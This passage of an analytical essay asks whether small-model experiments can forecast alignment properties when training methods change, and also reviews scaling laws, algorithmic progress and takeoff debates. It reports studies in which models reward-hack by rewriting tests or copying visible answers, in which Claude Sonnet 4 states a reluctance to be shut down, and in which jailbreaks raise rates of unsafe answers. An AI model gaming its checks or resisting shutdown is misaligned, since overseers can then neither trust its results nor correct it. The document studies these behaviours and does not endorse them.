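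Reinforcement learning does not always lead to a high exploit rate, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their broader post-training. Thaman counts Anthropic as further support because the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he classes as leaning more on reasoning, had a rate of 3.9%. But Sonnet 4.5 can also reason at length, so the difference between the two Sonnet models may only show that Anthropic got better at suppressing hacking.

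The rate also depended on the task and its environment. On harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, it rose in all 13 models. V3 went from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The two Claude 4.5 models rose from zero to between 1% and 2%, an increase too small to be reliable for either model. When Thaman made the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing stray files that contained answers, the average rate across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss of task success.

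### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing finished models can't show at which stage of training the hacking began. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained eight open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The task is a number puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, using each number once. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. During reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward when the test passes. The researchers check the arithmetic separately and never reveal the result to the model. They count a run as reward hacking if the test passes and the answer is wrong.

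When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, six of the eight models got better at the puzzle instead of learning to hack. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version trained for programming.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of them, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate close to zero. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 96% of puzzles for Qwen2.5-7B and above 80% for Qwen3-8B, but stayed near zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

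Measuring these models after fine-tuning would have shown almost no hacking at any size and given no sign of which one would later hack almost every time. This is a small-scale example of the situation the objection describes.

The hacking depended on the fine-tuning data as well as on reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from that data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles correctly. The cheating examples had given the model a tendency to cheat that was too weak to notice, and reinforcement learning amplified it. So knowing that a developer plans to add reinforcement learning is not enough to predict the result.

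The researchers also tested whether the habit spread to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed each model a few of the tests and hid the rest. Another AI model then judged whether a solution was a real attempt or had simply copied the visible answers. These are the shares of solutions that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests:

| Model | Before the puzzle training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
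|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B's cheating rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the three models reached 10% to 14%. The judge's agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its errors are unlikely to explain such a large change. The form of cheating also changed, from rewriting the test in the puzzle to copying answers in HumanEval, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than one way to cheat.

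The effect of model size in these experiments depended on the training recipe. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B hacked on about 60% of puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack. With prior fine-tuning on data that included cheating examples, the 7B model reached 96% when those examples made up 1.2% of the data, while the 3B model levelled off at about 19% in a separate experiment with 5%. That experiment used a smaller fine-tuning set, so the comparison is rough. A trend fitted to size would have pointed in opposite directions under the two recipes. The size effect is also hard to separate from the training method, because the researchers updated all the parameters of the small models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for the larger ones.

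### Longer reasoning and the wish to keep running

Letting a finished model reason for longer gives a cleaner comparison because the weights don't change. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where extra reasoning makes a model worse, and included 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to AI safety. One set is about survival. In a typical question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and is asked whether it is okay with that.

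Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answer the researchers consider safe, which expresses no wish to keep running, 60% of the time with the least reasoning and 47% with the most. OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at 71% to 72%.

The text of Sonnet 4's answers changed too. Without reasoning, it tended to say that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop but questioned whether the feeling was real or simulated. It is hard to say which answer is closer to what the model would do, because the questions measure only stated preferences, and a model could express reluctance and still accept shutdown.

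The survival questions are also the most striking of the fifteen cases. Gema and colleagues focused on them because their trends were clear, and report mostly flat or noisy results for the rest. Several models did give less safe answers about accepting changes to their goals when they went from no reasoning to some, but longer reasoning added little after that. Reasoning length moved a stated preference by 13 points in one model, but it usually had no clear effect.

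The study also compared failures caused by longer reasoning with failures caused by larger size. Longer reasoning did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier competition that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. But it lowered accuracy on new puzzles the researchers wrote, such as counting an apple and an orange in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probability statements. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on these puzzles fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. Someone using the size results to predict where longer reasoning would fail would therefore have looked at the wrong tasks.

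### Longer reasoning and honesty

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on a different property, honesty. They gave models dilemmas in which the honest choice means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a pay rise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model must recommend one of two options, which people had labelled beforehand as honest or deceptive.

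The researchers measured each model's choice in two ways. They either took the probabilities it gave the two options immediately after the question, or told it to deliberate first, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length. The models were Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, Qwen3 at 4B and 30B, and Olmo 3 at 7B.

Without deliberation, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Deliberation made them more likely to recommend it in every family and at every size, and longer deliberation generally helped more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was trained to reason, also became more honest with reasoning, but it made almost no difference whether the reasoning setting was low, medium or high.

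The content of the reasoning does not seem to explain this. Yuan and colleagues cut off each text before it revealed the decision and asked another model to predict the recommendation. The predictions were about 97% accurate when the original model went on to recommend honesty, but 53% accurate, close to guessing, when it recommended deception.

They propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer, or adding random noise to the model's activations changed a deceptive recommendation to an honest one much more often than the reverse. On this account, reasoning moves the model away from its first answer, and the model usually ends up at the honest one because it is more stable.

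If the account is right, the benefit of reasoning depends on which behaviour training made stable. The models in this study already favoured honesty, and reasoning strengthened that tendency. A model trained into a stable habit of hacking could become worse with more reasoning. This would also fit the contrast with Sonnet 4, which denied self-preservation in quick answers but not after long reasoning, although nobody has tested whether the same process was at work.

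Reasoning made the models' recommendations more honest overall, but mostly on different dilemmas. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the dilemmas on which reasoning had changed a deceptive recommendation to an honest one. On average, 17% of the dilemmas that changed in either model changed in both. A sweep could therefore predict that reasoning would help overall and still be wrong about which deceptive answers would remain. The study measures advice to a user, and Yuan and colleagues accept that this does not capture what a model would do itself under pressure.

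### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Researchers also want to know what kind of mistakes models make. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a confused one should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by running a model about 30 times or more on each question and splitting its average error into two parts:

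error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much the separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means that all its errors come from random variation between attempts. Suppose one model always passes the first of two software tests and always fails the second, while another model passes each test half the time. Both have an average error of 0.5, but the first model's error-incoherence is 0, and the second's is its variance divided by its average error, 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

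Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every model they tested. On a set of advanced science questions, the level of incoherence and its slope against reasoning length were nearly identical in all sizes of Qwen3, although the larger models were more accurate. The effect of size was less regular. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on the easy ones, while on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. In a regression that used both factors, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did.

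Models reason for longer about hard questions, so this doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. To control for difficulty, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that this may be because a long argument can justify more of the answer options, while a short one may be able to justify only one or two. The result would then be evidence about the questions, not the models.

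Deliberately changing the reasoning budget is the better test of mechanism. When the researchers did so, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so the effect was mostly opposite to the main trend. Averaging several attempts lowered error-incoherence much more, since it cancels scatter.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that "incoherence" sounds like an inability to pursue goals, when the measure covers only the mix of errors. A model that almost never fails can score as highly incoherent if its rare errors are scattered, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, contrary to the emphasis in the "Hot Mess" paper's abstract.

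In the discussion under *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Another defended the size results, pointing out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. Those two were a small survey of people's opinions and a toy task with models of up to 5 million parameters, but results were mixed in the third, actual language models. The team's revised summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence.

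The way error-incoherence is calculated gives another reason for caution. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is p. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to 90% therefore goes from 0.1 to 0.9, even if its goal stays the same. Greater ability can therefore look like greater incoherence on hard tasks. This can't explain everything, since incoherence fell with size on the easy questions. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

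### Mechanism and size compared

The five studies measure different things on different scales, so their numbers can't be averaged. They can still be set side by side:

| Property | Mechanism changes, size fixed | Size changes, recipe fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in tool use | 0.6% in V3, 13.9% in R1-Zero | No data |
| Reward hacking in the puzzle | Near zero to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B | Direction depends on the recipe |
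| Stated willingness to be switched off | Down 13 points, up 4 or flat, depending on the model | No data |
| Honest recommendations | More honest with reasoning | Reasoning helps at every size from 4B to 30B |
| Error-incoherence | Slightly lower with a larger reasoning budget in most models | Lower on easy questions, level or higher on hard ones |

A change in training shifted the rate of reward hacking by far more than any plausible reading error could explain. This doesn't show that mechanism matters more than size in general, because the models in the puzzle experiments differed in size by less than a factor of three. A trend that is weak over that range could become important over a factor of a thousand.

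Several results did carry over to other sizes, including two effects of reasoning. Reasoning increased honesty in models from 4B to 30B, and the link between reasoning length and error-incoherence had almost the same slope across Qwen3 model sizes. These results give some support for studying a new mechanism in small models, provided that someone has already built it into them.

A low rate of hacking under one training recipe often did not carry over to another. V3's rate predicted R1-Zero's poorly, and the fine-tuned Qwen models had low rates until reinforcement learning began. Sonnet 4's trend on the survival questions also did not appear in o3 or R1. A forecast of a trend's direction based on one developer's models can therefore be wrong for another's.

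In some cases, the mechanism changed and the property did not. Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking through both stages of the puzzle training at the original level of contamination. Such cases are probably more common than the published examples suggest, since researchers have more reason to write up a model that starts cheating than one that doesn't. The 15 sets of safety questions are useful here because Gema and colleagues reported the flat results along with the striking one. But longer reasoning is a milder change than new training, so those flat results are weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

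## Do new mechanisms appear first in small models?

Researchers can study a new mechanism in small models only if it works there, and one reply to the objection is that it usually does. People invent methods on small, cheap models and scale them up later, so anyone who follows small experiments should see a new mechanism while systems that use it are still too weak to be dangerous. Even if this year's sweep misses the mechanism, next year's can include it.

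### Methods that worked in small models

The Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, fits this reply well. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight GPUs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that their experiments took about 4×10^19 arithmetic operations, around a millionth of the compute in a large 2025 training run. Barnett also catalogued 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

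This list is biased in favour of the reply because it contains only methods that developers adopted. Researchers tend to drop a method that shows no benefit in its first small-scale test, so methods that help only in large models are less likely to be on the list.

Long reasoning also works in small models. DeepSeek first showed publicly that reinforcement learning alone could produce it, in the 671B model R1-Zero. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, then applied the same kind of training to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 mathematics problems and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy rose in all ten models. These are the results for the five general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models, in percent:

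| Size | Six mathematics benchmarks, before and after | AIME 2024 (competition problems), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.1 and 20.9 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 1.5B | 18.5 and 36.1 | 0.1 and 4.2 |
| 7B | 40.3 and 55.2 | 0.3 and 15.6 |
| 14B | 43.2 and 56.8 | 3.4 and 14.2 |
| 32B | 45.9 and 61.9 | 4.5 and 27.2 |

Someone who tested only the 0.5B model would have learned that the method works, but might have concluded from the AIME scores that it is useless on hard problems. At 32B, the same training added almost 23 points on AIME.

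Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the successes that a model already produces, which probably explains part of this pattern. Zeng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each training problem. With eight answers per problem, the untrained 0.5B model would get at least one right on 2.4% of the AIME problems and the untrained 32B model on 31%, if all the problems were equally hard. The smaller model would receive almost no reward to learn from. Zeng and colleagues found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the base model.

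### Methods that failed in small models

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports that it first tried reinforcement learning on 7B and 16B models, which "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME. Their answers got longer but also more repetitive. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to 32B, 230B and 671B models, and the company now advises researchers to use sufficiently large models when they test reinforcement learning from scratch.

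Whether a 7B model learned to reason at length depended on its earlier training, so the threshold isn't a fixed number of parameters. DeepSeek later applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, which learned to reason at length and beat GPT-4o. Alibaba had released the base model in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model came out, so the base model could not have learned long reasoning from a reasoning model's answers.

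Chain-of-thought prompting, an older method, has a similar history. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave models prompts containing eight worked examples with their intermediate steps. They tested five groups of models, ranging from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. With these prompts, the largest GPT and PaLM models solved more than twice as many problems from a school mathematics set. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters didn't improve, and small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning that made their answers worse. Someone who had tested only small models in 2022 would have concluded that written reasoning was harmful.

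The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to the models and training of 2022, but it no longer holds. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes a 1.5B model whose score rose from 4.3 to 74.4 on the 2025 AIME and from 16.4 to 46.7 on a set of advanced science questions after its developers trained it to reason.

This weakens the reply, because the benefit appeared in large models about three years before it appeared in small ones. Large models can also help small ones catch up. DeepSeek found that a 32B model trained on R1's answers did much better than the same base model trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning.

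### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a more general account of why a small test can mislead. Researchers usually express a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but they treat it as a function f(C). If an old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new algorithm needs C/f(C). A small test measures the gain at every scale if f is constant, but underestimates the gain at larger scales if f rises with C.

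They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made the pre-training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they ran ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. A newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, a better optimizer by 1.67, and moving the normalization step earlier by 1.87. The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

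Multiplying these gains by the gain from moving to the Transformer from the LSTM (an older architecture that reads text one token at a time) gives 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may do worse in a modern model than it did in the model it came from. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) brings the total to about 76×, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000×.

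The researchers then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each architecture they fitted

loss − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the floor. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. It follows from the definition of f that the Transformer's advantage grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9× at the weakest level of performance they compared and 29× at the strongest. They extrapolate it to about 77× at the compute levels of 2017.

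Most of the other changes seem to give the same gain at every scale. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements made after 2017, the Transformer's exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. But they tested a narrow range of sizes and did not run a separate scaling experiment for every component. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with higher estimates for mixture-of-experts models than Gundlach and colleagues' constant 2×. One estimated a 7× gain at 10^22 operations and the other 20× at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute.

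Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352× gain to the Transformer at 2023 compute levels, 3.7× to a better rule for choosing model size, and 2.6× to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360×, and the Transformer and the model-size rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

These larger figures are extrapolations from very small models, so the direction of the trend is much better established than its size. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even if the fitted curve still matched the measurement at 10^16 operations. The researchers also acknowledge that the LSTM might have scaled better with more tuning.

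Small experiments may also rank improvements wrongly. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using up to 10^19 operations and attributed a 12.0× gain from 2019 to 2025 to better data and a 3.7× gain to better model recipes. They warn that many improvements to models may help only at larger scales, and that careful data selection may matter less there. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that some methods that help large models did not improve their small model or made it slightly worse.

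### How the Kaplan rule went wrong

The Chinchilla rule for choosing model size corrected a mistake that researchers made by fitting a formula to small models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best number of parameters for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, which means increasing both by a factor of 3.2, and used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla. By then, developers had followed Kaplan's rule for GPT-3 and several later models, making them too large for the amount of data.

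Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. With N as the count without embeddings, Pearce and Song approximate the full count as

N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

At 10 million parameters, the embeddings are about half of the model. At 10 billion, they are about 1%, so ignoring them makes almost no difference. Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and many were small enough for leaving out the embeddings to matter. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and fitted the rule to the same runs with and without the embeddings. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

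Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found related causes in more than 900 training runs. Kaplan's team had not counted the computation in the last layer. They had also started every run with the same long warm-up, a period of smaller learning steps, which took up too much of a small model's training. On one dataset, counting the last layer lowered the exponent from 0.84 to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up lowered it to 0.60. Adjusting the learning-rate schedule made little difference, and tuning the optimizer for each model size brought the exponent to 0.50.

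Their largest model had only 901 million parameters, so small experiments can recover the right rule, but only if researchers correct for effects that fade as models grow. Kaplan's team was unlikely to notice the problem in their own results because the two rules perform almost equally well at small scales. According to a formula in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, following Kaplan's rule increases the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

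### Seeing a mechanism and seeing its eventual size

The reply is right that researchers can often detect a mechanism in a small model and then include it in a sweep. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, showed that the Transformer beats the LSTM even in tiny models. But a single small experiment is weak evidence of how strong the mechanism will eventually be. Someone who measured a 7.9× gain and assumed it was constant would be wrong by a factor of about ten at 2017 compute. Testing several sizes gives a trend, but extrapolating it far can leave a wide range of forecasts, in this case from 485× to 35,860×.

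The benefits of some mechanisms might not appear in small models at all. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of an algorithm that makes small models worse and large ones better. For example, a hypothetical method with a gain of 0.8× at 10^17 operations would be worse than the old one. If its gain grew as fast as the Transformer's did, it would reach 1.5× at 10^18 and about 73× at 10^24. A laboratory that tested the method only at 10^17 would abandon it.

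Forethought argues that methods whose gains grow with scale become easier to find as compute grows, since even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. If so, those with the most compute may discover such methods first, and the methods could already be powerful when found. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may partly fit this pattern. Forethought thinks its gains probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because there is no agreed way to measure how far they extend beyond the training tasks.

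### Alignment effects in small models

An effect on an alignment property could also appear in a small model but have a very different size in a large one. Researchers have produced reward hacking in a model with only 0.6B parameters, so the tendency doesn't require a large model, but its rate is harder to predict from small models. In the puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, whether the smaller or larger Qwen model hacked more depended on the training recipe.

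Model size could plausibly raise or lower the rate of shortcuts. A small model may fail at the honest solution so often that training mostly rewards the shortcut. But a larger model working in a coding environment may find exploits that a small one would miss, for example by reading the script that checks its work. If a small model never uses that kind of exploit, it might only be because it couldn't find one.

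Sampling noise can also hide a small effect. In the invented laboratory from earlier sections, recipe A gives a hacking rate of 1% at every size. If recipe B gave 1.2% at 1B and 13% at 1,000B, a test of 10,000 tasks per recipe at 1B would show a difference of about 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.15 points. The researchers could reasonably attribute that difference to chance.

DeepSeek's safety tests found a large effect of this kind between two models of the same size, V3 and R1. Without the company's external safety filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of test questions and R1 to 25.2%. When testers wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, the rates rose to 36.4% and 85.9%. The comparison can't show whether the same gap would have appeared in a pair of 7B models. Studies of how a new mechanism affects alignment at several model sizes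 are still much rarer than studies of performance.

### Secrecy in laboratories

The reply also assumes that outsiders can see the small experiments. Barnett's list covers only published methods in open models, but a company can release a model without publishing its method, as OpenAI did with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, and Zeng and colleagues followed with their small models in March. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reported similar self-correction that month in a 2B model that handles images. The public could use a reasoning model about six months before these small reproductions appeared.

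Public hints had appeared as early as 2022, when researchers described STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own chains of thought when they lead to correct answers. But few people could have known from STaR how much capability this kind of training would add, and the developers who were finding out did not have to publish their results.

Laboratory employees can see the small runs and test them for alignment problems before scaling up. Outsiders depend on what the company discloses and may find it harder to check for themselves. Barnett found that, among methods that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median new method in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations to develop, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than most university groups have.

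## Does the continuity of deep learning progress answer the objection?

Another reply to the objection assumes that AI progress is continuous. If so, the first dangerous system will differ only slightly from the systems just before it. Researchers could then repeat their sweeps with each generation, and no single step would be large enough to make the latest results useless.

People use "continuity" for at least three claims:

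- Continuity over time: the capability of the best systems rises from month to month without sudden jumps.
- Continuity in compute: capability rises smoothly as developers spend more computation on training.
- Continuity of alignment: properties such as honesty or the rate of reward hacking change gradually as capability rises.

The reply depends on continuity of alignment, but most of the evidence concerns capability. A continuous curve can also be very steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* uses the example of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height, but nobody would want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them.

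### Christiano's argument for gradual progress

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is the transition to AI far more capable than people. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the normal 3% or so, so the world would already look very different before growth was at its fastest.

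His main argument is that before anyone can build an incredibly intelligent AI, someone can probably build a slightly worse one that is almost as valuable, and has an incentive to do so. If a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have made a profit by spending half as much on an AI that would only transform the world. He also thinks that AI progress has rarely depended on a single key insight.

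Pope attributed the gap between chimpanzees and humans to the loss of learning at death. Christiano instead argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is optimizing it. Developers do optimize for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve steadily.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that any powerful AI will have precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. For example, the Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower, and in the year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a currency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

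His clearest example is a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 generations an average of 0.999 leaves practically none, while an average of 1.001 gives about 22 million. The physics is continuous, but a tiny change in the design makes an enormous difference to the outcome.

These examples show that gradual improvements in a technology can have abrupt effects. But Yudkowsky chose them because they fit his argument, so they don't show how often this happens.

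### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 points a year and then rose by 200 at once, the jump counted as 100 years. By 2020 the group had found ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The researchers searched for suspected jumps, so we can't use the list to estimate what share of technologies have one.

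Byrnes expects a sudden change in AI, but he concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

Christiano's economic criterion has few precedents to test it against. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for a fast doubling that didn't follow a slower one. In one near miss, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the preceding 1,200 years. Kokotajlo doesn't count this case because output had doubled earlier and then declined between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

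AI has had at least one abrupt change. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that Go programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of Go strategy and after three days of training overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its rating rose fairly smoothly over those three days. Progress that is smooth in compute can therefore look like a jump to anyone who sees only the match results.

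Progress in language models has become more continuous over time. In Epoch AI's index, the arrival of reasoning models brought a modest one-off jump and then a steeper slope. But forecasters can still misjudge the speed of a trend that has no large jumps. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd projected the trend to the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that his projections were too low, even though the four sources of progress he had named (pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and scaffolds) all kept working.

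### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have also argued over whether capability rises smoothly with compute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply.

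In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a grader gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right with probability p scores p^10:

| Accuracy on each part | Score on the whole answer |
|---|---|
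| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Under exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, accuracy on each part of an answer could improve steadily while the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic looked smooth when nearly correct answers received partial credit. It also reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large benchmark collection appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could hide gradual gains.

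Later work partly revived the idea of a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) reports that fine-tuning a small model on a task can bring out an ability that otherwise appears only in larger models. The results sometimes predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

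Many apparent jumps in capability came from the scoring, but probably not all of them. All-or-nothing scores still matter for safety, because a ten-step cyberattack may fail if one step fails. The dispute over whether the jumps were real doesn't settle the objection, because it mainly concerned models of different sizes that gained their abilities through the same kind of pre-training, and the objection is about what happens when the mechanism changes.

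### Where a new paradigm would start

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) responds to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argues that developers have adopted new paradigms when the old one stopped turning extra scale into better results efficiently. While language models keep improving, laboratories have little reason to risk a switch. If progress stalls, he predicts, they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and then scaling will continue. He concludes that a new paradigm will most likely start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate."

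If he is right, a forecaster can extrapolate the present capability trend through a change of paradigm. The claim about the rate is doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. The claim about the starting point assumes that laboratories notice a new method just as it catches up with the old one.

Laboratories may notice a new method at a small scale and then train it at a large one. Alexander himself says that laboratories could quickly give a new paradigm all the compute they already have. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as C^0.28, where C is compute. If a new method followed the same pattern, a laboratory might find it level with the old one and then train it with 100 times as much compute. The result would match a run of the old method with about 360 times as much, so the new method would add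 a jump worth a factor of about 3.6 in compute. Most people would still call that fairly continuous, but a method whose advantage grew faster would bring a larger jump.

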